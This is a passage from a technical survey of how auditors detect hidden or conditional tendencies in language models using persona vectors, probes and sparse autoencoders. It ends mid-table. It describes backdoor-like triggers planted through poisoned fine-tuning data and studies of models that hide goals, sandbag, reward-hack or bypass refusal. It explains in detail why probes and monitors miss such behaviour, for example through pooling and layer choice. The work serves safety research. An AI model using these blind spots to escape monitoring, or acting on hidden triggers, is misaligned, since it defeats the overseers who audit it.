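Averaging discards information in the individual scores. In the 1 percent example, ten of the 1,000 positive examples are shifted by four standard deviations. About eight of those ten would score above 3 along $u$, compared with the one or two of the 1,000 expected by chance. A histogram of the scores would therefore show a cluster that can't be seen from the mean.

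*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses this problem in general. When the shifted fraction of $n$ observations is below about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 3 percent for $n = 1{,}000$, a sum does not reveal the shift, but a test for an excess of high scores can. According to the paper's formula for large samples, the smallest detectable shift in this example is about 1.5 standard deviations. An auditor could therefore gain a lot by looking at extreme scores instead of averages, but only along a direction worth checking, and only if $p$ is above zero.

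The persona-vector recipe partly addresses this problem by discarding positive answers that a judge scores below 50 for the trait. If the tendency is active in 1 percent of 1,000 positive answers, a perfect judge would keep only those ten. In the simplified model above, a vector computed from those ten would have an AUROC of about 71 percent, up from 52 without the filter. The filter helps only if the judge recognises the behaviour and the prompts produce it at least occasionally.

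Some behaviours appear only once in thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, a contrast set of 1,000 answers has less than a 10 percent chance of containing it.

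Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by steering the model towards harm and then correcting for the steering. If $\pi(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, and $q(x)$ is the steered model's, the estimated rate from $k$ steered answers is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_B(x_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B$ is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. This could estimate a rate of one in 10,000 from just 500 samples. But it requires a direction that makes the behaviour common, which is what an auditor of a hidden tendency lacks. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate on one prompt says little about the next.

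### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Fine-tuning can produce a model that almost never behaves badly on standard tests but does so at a substantial rate on prompts that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only hide it.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10, 20 or 30 percent poisoned recipes. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version with a reference to the sea. For example, "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" became "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip".

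They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, whatever the question. In another experiment, they trained on insecure code first and then on helpful conversations. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
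| 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | Making money in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

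The bad answers under a cue were broad, like those of an ordinary emergently misaligned model, and not limited to fish or code. Training on helpful conversations afterwards reduced the conditional behaviour much more than mixing did, but did not remove it completely.

Inoculation prompting, another remedy, produced stranger triggers. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example, so that the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour and the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The instruction then becomes a trigger, as do some harmless prompts, such as a request to be maximally truth-seeking. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Telling the trained model never to adopt unexpected characters could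 make it call itself Hitler. An auditor who knew only the behaviour would be unlikely to guess this trigger.

A model can learn to confine misaligned behaviour mostly to prompts with a trigger, even if its training data contains no harmless examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice only, always with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12 to 23 percent of the time with the instruction and 0 to 1 percent of the time without it. Reworded instructions were about half as effective in the one model tested, so an auditor may not need the exact wording. Containment was weaker for bad financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6 to 16 percent of the time even without the instruction.

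These cues came from artificial datasets, but a similar effect has appeared in more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in their tasks during reinforcement learning on production environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This gap arose without a planted trigger, because the safety training covered chat-like situations better than agentic ones.

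Inoculation prompting also worked better in that setting, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. One likely reason is that the models trained on their own outputs. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the answers and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

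### What a persona vector would see

Dubiński and colleagues measured their models' answers but not their activations, so how a persona vector would behave on these models can only be inferred. An evil vector built in the usual way, from prompts that openly ask for evil, would probably be reasonable. On ordinary questions, its projection should stay near baseline because the model is behaving normally. If the misalignment works through the same direction, the projection should rise under the Python-string cue, as it did under the trigger in Su and colleagues' persona-switch models. The auditor would then have a working vector but no reason to test it on prompts that trigger the misalignment.

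A contrast set meant to capture the conditional tendency itself would have the dilution problem. If the rate of misaligned answers approximates $p$, and $d$ is again four standard deviations, the difference for GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code is about 0.9 standard deviations with the Python-string cue and at most 0.016 on ordinary questions. These figures could understate the signal, because a cue might shift the activations on every prompt even if only some of the answers are misaligned.

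Whether the standard prompts activate the tendency also depends on the wording that happened to be used in training. The usual prompts for an evil vector closely resemble "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so they would set off the hidden behaviour in a model inoculated with that sentence, though the auditor might mistake it for ordinary obedience. The same prompts don't mention the sea, so they would probably not set off the behaviour in the fish model.

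An auditor who did suspect a cue could not simply compare prompts with and without it, since the difference would also capture the cue's ordinary meaning. A better comparison subtracts the same difference in the original model:

$$v = \big(\bar h^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{cue}} - \bar h^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{no cue}}\big) - \big(\bar h^{\text{original}}_{\text{cue}} - \bar h^{\text{original}}_{\text{no cue}}\big).$$

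What remains is the change in the model's response to the cue. Some of that may be harmless, such as better recognition of Python.

Activations from inoculated models suggest that the obstacle is indeed the data. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt attached, in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. The inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they computed the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the answer and the average activation over the inoculated training examples.

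This similarity predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back. Its rank correlation with the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the prompts' similarity in meaning. In a second experiment, the hidden behaviour was writing in capital letters. Similarity of activations again predicted it well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in meaning had a slightly negative correlation with it.

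Kwon and colleagues did not need an elaborate reader, because cosine similarity with a fixed vector is a linear measurement apart from the division by length. They did need the training context to compute the reference vector. A developer has that context and could make the same comparison for any suspicious part of the training data, but an outside auditor usually could not. The result is also a correlation, and they did not test whether moving an activation towards the reference brings the behaviour back.

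### Traits that a model will not show

A contrast set can also fail when both prompts activate the tendency. If the tendency is active in a fraction $p_+$ of the positive examples and $p_-$ of the negative ones, the difference in means is $(p_+ - p_-)\,d\,u$, which is zero when both prompts always activate the tendency and when neither ever does.

The audit of 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found traits that steering could not strengthen for different reasons. The researchers scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and again at the maximum strength of 2.5, averaging over several layers. They sorted the traits into three classes:

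- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it.
- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains no more than 10, or the recipe fails to produce a usable contrast at all.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, and the researchers treated "evil" separately. The labels depend on the cutoff, since moving it from 10 points to 5 or 15 changed up to ten of them per model. A ceiling also affects the natural class, because a trait that already scores above 90 cannot gain more than 10 points, however good the vector is.

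All nine traits about acting as an agent, including "ethical", were labelled natural in both models. This label describes how the models answer ordinary questions. The fish model would probably get the same label, because its answers to those questions were fine.

"Intractable" covers several kinds of failure. When a vector exists but does not steer, the cause might be poor data, the wrong layer or a trait that no single direction controls. For the "evil" trait in gpt-oss-20b, the problem was clearly the data. The model refused to produce evil answers whenever the word appeared in its system prompt, so the positive set was empty and had no average to compute.

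The researchers worked around this by extracting the vector from an existing published fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b that puts completing the task above honesty and consent. The usual method worked on this version, with average evil scores of 56 for the positive answers and 4 for the negative ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model at layer 14 raised its average evil score to 62. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have scored either very high or very low. In some of the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning began to move towards harm, then identified the problem and changed course.

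The original model therefore responded to a direction that could not be derived from its own answers, though it might never produce evil answers without steering. The study also lacked a control with random vectors of the same length, and gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers.

Researchers can also work around an empty positive set without asking the model to write bad answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write an answer under a neutral prompt, then fed that answer back to it twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions from many such differences for each of four topics,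 and the resulting subspaces overlapped heavily.

Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Deleting it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked learning from the training data altogether, not just generalization beyond it.

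These directions existed in a well-behaved model before anyone trained it to misbehave, so an auditor cannot determine from their presence whether a model has a hidden disposition. In the earlier notation, $v$ can be present in every model of a family even when only one has learned an $\alpha(x)$ that activates it.

### What the extraction recipe requires

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the recipe of Chen and colleagues cannot extract a direction when no answer passes its filter. At the earliest stages of training, their model either wrote incoherently or failed to express the trait, so they could not tell whether a direction already existed. Once some answers passed, the pass rate mattered little, and vectors from stages with low pass rates could steer as strongly as later ones. This fits the purpose of filtering, since a few answers that express the trait are more useful than a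 larger set diluted with answers that don't.

Lu and colleagues applied the prompt-writing step to 240 traits and kept only those for which enough opposed answers scored at least 50 points apart. This is sensible quality control, but a map of traits built this way omits those that prompts cannot bring out.

A trait that passes the filter can still have the wrong vector for the situation an auditor cares about. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for the same traits while prompting the model to play different characters, and finds that the vectors depend substantially on the character. Probes built on the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from it. If a trigger switches the model to another character, a shift of size $d$ may lie at an angle $\theta$ to the auditor's vector, which reduces its projection from $d$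 to $d\cos\theta$. Adding examples from the other character might fix this, but adding more from the default assistant would not.

### Working back from the behaviour to its trigger

An auditor who can guess what a model might do, but not when, could try to work backwards from the response to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in a 2025 progress report, assuming that they knew the hidden response and that the trigger was a concept, such as fruit, rather than an arbitrary string. They looked for a change to the activations that would make the model give the response on harmless prompts, and hoped that this change would resemble the trigger.

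Their simplest method uses gradients, which measure how the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. Here the loss is low when the model is likely to give the hidden response. The researchers averaged the gradient over harmless prompts to get $\bar g$, then computed

$$s = W_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\bar g,$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each entry of $s$ estimates how much a small step along one latent's direction would change the loss. A second method searches for a larger change, made from as few latents as possible:

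$$\min_z\; L(W_{\text{out}} z) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $L$ is the loss after adding $W_{\text{out}}z$ to the activations.

Both methods worked on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused to discuss fruit. The top latents concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", without the part that mentions fruit.

A second model gave its fixed response only if the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The gradient method first found latents for snow, along with unrelated ones. Given prompts about snow, it then found latents for fruit. The search over larger changes found both at once. A simple detector for two conditions, such as the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, would behave this way. Its gradient is zero when both inputs are zero, but once one input is 1, increasing the other has an immediate effect. A larger change can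 activate the neuron by raising both inputs together.

For a blind test, Hua trained the third model to use prophetic language when a prompt mentioned astrology. Qin, who knew only about the prophetic language, had to find the trigger. The search produced a short list of latents, some for astrological signs and divine guidance, and some irrelevant, such as email. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these ideas and checking which combinations produced prophetic language.

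The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of the leading latents concerned peanuts. The researchers also tested the unmodified model on ordinary facts, hoping to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons. The search again found vectors that produced the answer, but they had no recognisable link to Mars. At one of three layers, the gradient method's top ten latents included one related to Mars, alongside latents for punishment, clothing and waste.

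The failures are consistent with the search inducing the behaviour without finding what normally causes it. The search rewards any change that produces the response, whether that change activates the trigger detector or bypasses it and directly makes the response's words more likely. The researchers fine-tuned only the second half of each toy model and searched in earlier layers, so any change had to pass through the whole learned mechanism. They fine-tuned the banana model at every layer, so part of its detector may have come before the point where they intervened. The toy models' fixed responses may also have made their triggers unusually easy to recover.

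The search needed a known target response even in the toy cases. Versions without one, which looked for any large change in the later layers, failed on the fruit model, and the researchers abandoned them. Antoun and colleagues had more success locating the parts of a backdoor with sparse autoencoders, but they already knew the trigger. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour cannot define a loss to minimise or build a contrast set.

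## Tendencies spread across layers and tokens

A tendency can be active while a model answers yet barely show up in the single vector an auditor keeps, because that vector omits most of the information in the model's activations. The persona-vector recipe averages activations over an answer's tokens at one layer, and many probes read only the last token.

A method may miss an active tendency simply because the auditor applied it at the wrong layer or token position, when another would have shown the tendency clearly. A tendency is distributed only if it is hard to detect at every individual position and much easier to detect with a method that combines several, and few published results show both.

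### How pooling loses a signal

Suppose a direction $v$ gives each token in a 200-token answer a score $s_t = v \cdot h_t$, and ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1. In answers that show the tendency, five tokens score four standard deviations higher. The score at any one of those five tokens would separate answers with the tendency from those without it almost perfectly. Averaging over all 200 tokens reduces the difference to $5 \times 4/200 = 0.1$, while the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, which gives an AUROC of 84 percent.

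Taking the maximum avoids the dilution, but the largest of many noisy scores is high even when no token is affected. Among 200 ordinary scores it is typically about 2.7, so a single token shifted by 4 stands out only modestly. With five such tokens, the largest score is typically about 5.2, and the maximum works very well. If every token is shifted by 0.1 instead, the maximum is nearly worthless, while the mean is as useful as it was with five shifted tokens. The table gives AUROCs for independent, normally distributed noise, assuming that when only a few tokens are affected, the last token is not one of them.

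| Where the signal is | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, shifted by 4 | 84% | Over 99% | 50% |
| One token, shifted by 4 | 58% | 92% | 50% |
| All 200 tokens, shifted by 0.1 | 84% | 58% | 53% |

The maximum also depends on text length. A threshold of 4 would flag about 0.6 percent of harmless 200-token texts but 96 percent of harmless 100,000-token texts, because noise is more likely to cross the threshold at least once in a longer text.

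Attention pooling learns where to look. It adds a second vector $q$ and computes a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}.$$

If the five informative positions each get 20 times the weight of any other, the shift rises from 0.1 to 1.36, while the noise rises only to 0.16. But learning $q$ requires examples in which the tendency is active, and the learned $q$ may give the most weight to the wrong tokens in unfamiliar text.

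Dilution affects persona vectors twice, first when the method averages over tokens to compute the direction and again when an answer's average is projected onto it. With 1,000 answers in each class and 4,096 dimensions of independent noise, a vector built from whole-answer averages would have a cosine of about 0.44 with the true direction, compared with 0.95 for one built from the five tokens alone. Projecting an answer's average onto the whole-answer vector would give an AUROC of only 67 percent.

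### Pooling in deception, sycophancy and misuse probes

The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence appears in a dataset's examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their sycophancy examples followed a template in which only the end of the reply showed whether the assistant had echoed the user's false belief. On new examples, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes did worst. In one example, the attention probe put 38 percent of its weight on the answer word.

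The order reversed for high-stakes requests, where the whole situation matters. The best mean-pooled probe reached 0.774, and the last-token probes reached about 0.69. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in Llama-3.3-70B, where last-token probes consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum across tokens came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have indicated the stakes.

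Mean pooling hid sycophancy that a linear probe could detect at one token. This failure came from a poor choice of pooling, and we can infer little from it about sycophancy in ordinary conversation, where no template puts the evidence at the end.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research probed for deception by scoring every token of the answer and averaging the scores. Bajwa and Poesio report that the Apollo probe, at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.964 on role-played deception. Their own best probe, which also used mean pooling but on an 8-billion-parameter model, reached only 0.706 on the same test. They suggest that model size explains the gap, so mean pooling may not be the cause.

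The dilution is extreme in very long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and tested the probes on requests buried in large amounts of code and on harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

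| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum for each of 20 heads, then the sum | 0.0% | 82.1% |

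The two linear probes learn their direction the same way and differ only in how they pool scores. Changing the pooling cut misses from 99 percent to under 2 percent, so the direction was adequate and averaging had diluted its signal. The 20-head probe had the opposite problem. It flagged most harmless prompts because it took the maximum over so many tokens. Short windows were a good compromise and didn't require training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources. These probes detect what users ask for, so they are evidence about pooling and not about hidden tendencies in the model.

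A direction fitted under one pooling rule may also fail under another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers fitted directions at the last token. Taking the maximum over all tokens then did worse than using the last token in every case, but they did not fit a direction on all the tokens. For hallucination detection, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings on raw activations, but beat it in all twelve when a small network first transformed each token's activation.

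A probe that reads too early could miss a model's representation of a task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models form a transferable representation of a task shortly before they need it, although weaker signs of the task persist throughout.

### Contributions that add up across layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a projection at a late layer includes what every earlier layer wrote. If $\Delta_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, the projection after layer $L$ is

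$$v \cdot h_L = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v \cdot \Delta_\ell.$$

Suppose an active tendency makes each of 32 layers add 0.25 along $v$, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each layer. Measuring one layer's output along $v$ would detect the tendency with an AUROC of 57 percent. By the last layer, the total shift is 8 and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, which raises the AUROC to 84 percent. A behaviour built from many weak contributions can therefore be detectable at one late layer, even if an auditor who inspected each layer's output separately would find little.

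The sum does not help if every layer writes along a different direction. For 32 perpendicular directions, the total shift has a length of only $0.25\sqrt{32} \approx 1.4$, while the noise along it is still 5.7, so the AUROC falls back to 57 percent. Measuring each layer's output along that layer's own direction and adding the 32 scores would recover the 84 percent. This method is still linear, but it requires the output of every layer. Crosscoders, which learn one sparse dictionary for several layers at once, suit this kind of structure.

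A signal can also disappear before the auditor reads it, because a later layer may subtract what an earlier one added. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered a model's judgement of the emotions in a story. The effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that when a narrow part of the residual stream was rotated at an early layer, by about 102 degrees on average across ten models, later layers partly undid the rotation.

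*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that steering sparse-autoencoder features at a single layer changed no outputs. The paper attributes this to later layers compensating and to copies of the information elsewhere. Steering a direction that the model never used would produce the same result, so these explanations need separate tests.

To measure directly where the signal enters, one could split each layer's update into its attention and MLP parts and project both onto a candidate direction, as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes. *First-Order Steering* (2026) summarises the spread of steering vectors across layers with an "effective layer count", which equals $K$ when $K$ layers contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. For stylistic habits such as using bullet points, steering at more layers helped some models but not others.

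Many behaviours can be steered at a single layer if it is the right one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering worked best between 35 and 52 percent of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63 and 70 percent in Qwen2.5. An effective method could therefore appear to fail if it is tested on one model at the layer that worked best in another.

The best layer for steering may be a poor one for detection. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes requests best at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best for both from layers 6 to 10. For deception, the detection and steering ranges overlapped.

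Al Zami and colleagues give an example of a badly chosen layer. On lies about hazardous knowledge, the benchmark's mean-pooled probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well but detected none of them at the benchmark's strict threshold.

A probe can fail because its direction is wrong, even when it reads from the right location. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe did poorly on sandbagging, although a probe trained on sandbagging itself worked well at the same layer and with the same pooling rule. Reading more layers would therefore have been the wrong fix for the role-play probe.

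### Where triggers and refusals act

Gaperon's detection of the Latin phrase that switches it from English to French is distributed across many early attention heads, each contributing a little. Later stages are concentrated in fewer heads. When Lasnier and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, at most about ten stood out. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that most clearly mattered for both the trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32.

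Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for models trained on so much of it. Other heads may also be able to compensate for the disabled ones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) likewise found no single head that explained how a steering vector improved reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, though the vector might largely bypass attention.

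The French trigger is spread over many attention heads, but their outputs add up in the residual stream. Methods that read a single layer can therefore still detect it, for example with the latents that Antoun and colleagues found.

Refusal is harder to monitor from one layer because a later part of the network can override it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. But more than half of the new answers were degenerate, and only 42 percent counted as bypassing refusal.

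Zhong and Li then tried to bring refusal back by adding the refusal direction as well. Refusals reached only 2.6 percent when they added it at layer 14, but 42.8 percent at layer 22 and 65.5 percent at layers 22 and 24 together. They conclude that the model computes refusal in earlier layers, and that in late layers the persona controls whether the model expresses it.

If a vector added at layer 20 stops a model from refusing, an auditor's refusal probe at layer 14 would still give exactly the same score on the prompt, because the vector cannot change the prompt's activations at earlier layers. Fine-tuning that amounts to adding a constant vector at a late layer would have the same effect. A linear probe would miss even a change this simple because it reads a layer before the change.

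The experiment is less informative about where personas normally act. Deleting the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8 percent, but Zhong and Li had just added the vector at that layer. Deleting it at layer 18 did nothing, as expected, because the vector had not yet been added. Deletion at later layers is more informative. It restored refusals to 85.9 percent at layer 22 but only 49.8 percent at layer 24, so within a few layers much of the persona's effect no longer depended on its original direction.

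### Readers that combine layers and tokens

A fair test of whether a tendency is spread across layers and tokens keeps the training data fixed and gives the probe more activations to read. *Telling FIBS* nearly does this. Its linear probes and small neural networks each read one token at one layer, and the paper averages their scores across layers. Its small transformer and covariance probe read many tokens from the same layers and combine the layers before scoring.

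Covariance can preserve a signal that the mean loses. In the 200-token example, suppose five tokens shift by four standard deviations along $v$ and five others shift equally far the other way. The mean does not change, but the variance of the scores rises from 1 to about 1.8.

The researchers used the probes to monitor AI agents that were secretly working on a side task. On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, so reading more tokens added little. After each action, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, followed by a ready-made answer. This may have helped the one-token probes, because it lets attention gather evidence from the whole transcript at one position.

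Kimi K3 was the exception. The two wide readers reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the small network and 0.89 for the linear probe. Size does not explain this, because the covariance probe had half as many parameters as the small networks. Training settings might explain part of it, since the researchers had tuned them on another model, and better settings for Kimi K3 raised the small network's validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. The result is still among the better evidence that useful information can lie beyond one token, but it does not isolate the benefit of reading from more places, because the wide readers were also nonlinear.

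Even a probe that reads across many layers and tokens depends on the tendency being active. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. The transformer probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2 percent of the same denials when the prompt identified a free user, for whom the model behaves normally.

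### Directions and tendencies over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues traced how a factuality direction reverses from turn to turn. They fitted the direction in Gemma 3 27B using general yes-or-no questions, then replayed a conversation in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. To measure the effect, they computed

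$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the factuality score of an answer, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one. For questions about chakras the margin turned negative, while for basic science it stayed positive.

The reversal appeared in most layers where the direction had worked, so choosing another layer would not have prevented it. It also depended on the role the model was playing. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. Averaging over such a conversation could give a result near zero even though each turn was readable on its own. Fictional stories caused much smaller changes, and a final turn in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers partly restored the margin.

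The direction may have followed what the model would assert. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 percent to zero during the conversation, so its answers changed along with the scores. Lampinen and colleagues had tried to separate factuality from behaviour by including prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite, but this did not prevent the reversal. The direction would fail here as a lie detector, though it might still work for monitoring the role the model had adopted.

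Some properties exist only across several turns, such as whether a user has supplied enough information for a task. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested probes for this property on 423 conversations in which the requirements appeared one at a time. Probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers of three of the four models. Linear probes trained on the conversations, using the last token at one layer, reached 0.925 to 0.935 in all four.

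A property that spans many turns can still be read from a single position. The single-question probes had the wrong direction, since the new direction lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the space of the old ones. But a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did about as well. When Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same turn number, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.76 and 0.86. The probes may have relied partly on the text and length of the conversation, and less on the model's own assessment.

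The evidence for tendencies of the model itself is mostly behavioural. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) simulated a lonely retiree who became dependent on a chatbot. GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. GPT-4o's average would still have been 9.4 if it had scored 10 on the other nine turns. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) reports that in mental-health conversations, models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start but were more likely to give way when the pressure built slowly, typically in later turns.

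These studies measured text, so they don't show whether the activations drift gradually or change suddenly when the model gives in. A contrast set of single questions would contain no examples of either. An auditor should collect activations from late in long conversations before concluding that such a tendency has no direction.

Detecting a very gradual tendency might require adding up evidence over turns. If each answer shifted a score by 0.2 standard deviations, a single answer would give an AUROC of 56 percent and the average of 50 answers would give 84 percent. These figures assume that the noise is independent between answers. In a real conversation the topic persists, so much of the noise would not average out.

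## What sparse dictionaries recover and what they still assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from ordinary text, so an auditor can search its latents for anything suspicious without first naming a trait or building a contrast set. This would help with the model that became misaligned when a question mentioned the sea, since few auditors would think to write contrasting prompts on that topic. But each latent can represent only certain patterns, and the training loss determines which patterns get a latent.

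### What a single latent can represent

Each latent measures the activation $h$ along one encoder direction $w_j$ and contributes to the reconstruction along one decoder direction. In the simplest design, it is active when $w_j \cdot h > -b_j$, where $b_j$ is its offset. This boundary is flat, like a linear probe's, so a single latent can isolate only what a linear probe could.

Several latents together can cover a behaviour that no single latent covers. In the ring example from earlier, the behaviour occurs at $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ but not at the centre. Four latents that switch on when $x_1 > 1$, $x_1 < -1$, $x_2 > 1$ and $x_2 < -1$ cover the whole ring and stay off at the centre. Each has perfect precision but catches only a quarter of the cases, for an F1 score of 0.4. An auditor who inspects latents one at a time might therefore see four minor oddities and not connect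 them.

If the behaviour occurred only at the centre, no latent of this kind could isolate it, because any half of the plane that contains the centre also contains at least two of the ring points. The auditor would have to notice that all four ring latents were off.

Two latents are enough to represent exclusive-or, one active when $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$ and the other when $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$. But an SAE could reconstruct the four input points just as accurately with one latent for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$, so the auditor would still have to work out the exclusive-or from those two latents.

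Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which shapes suit each design. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input. In SpaDE, their own alternative, a latent's strength depends on the distance between the activation and a learned point.

| Design | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
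|---|---|---|
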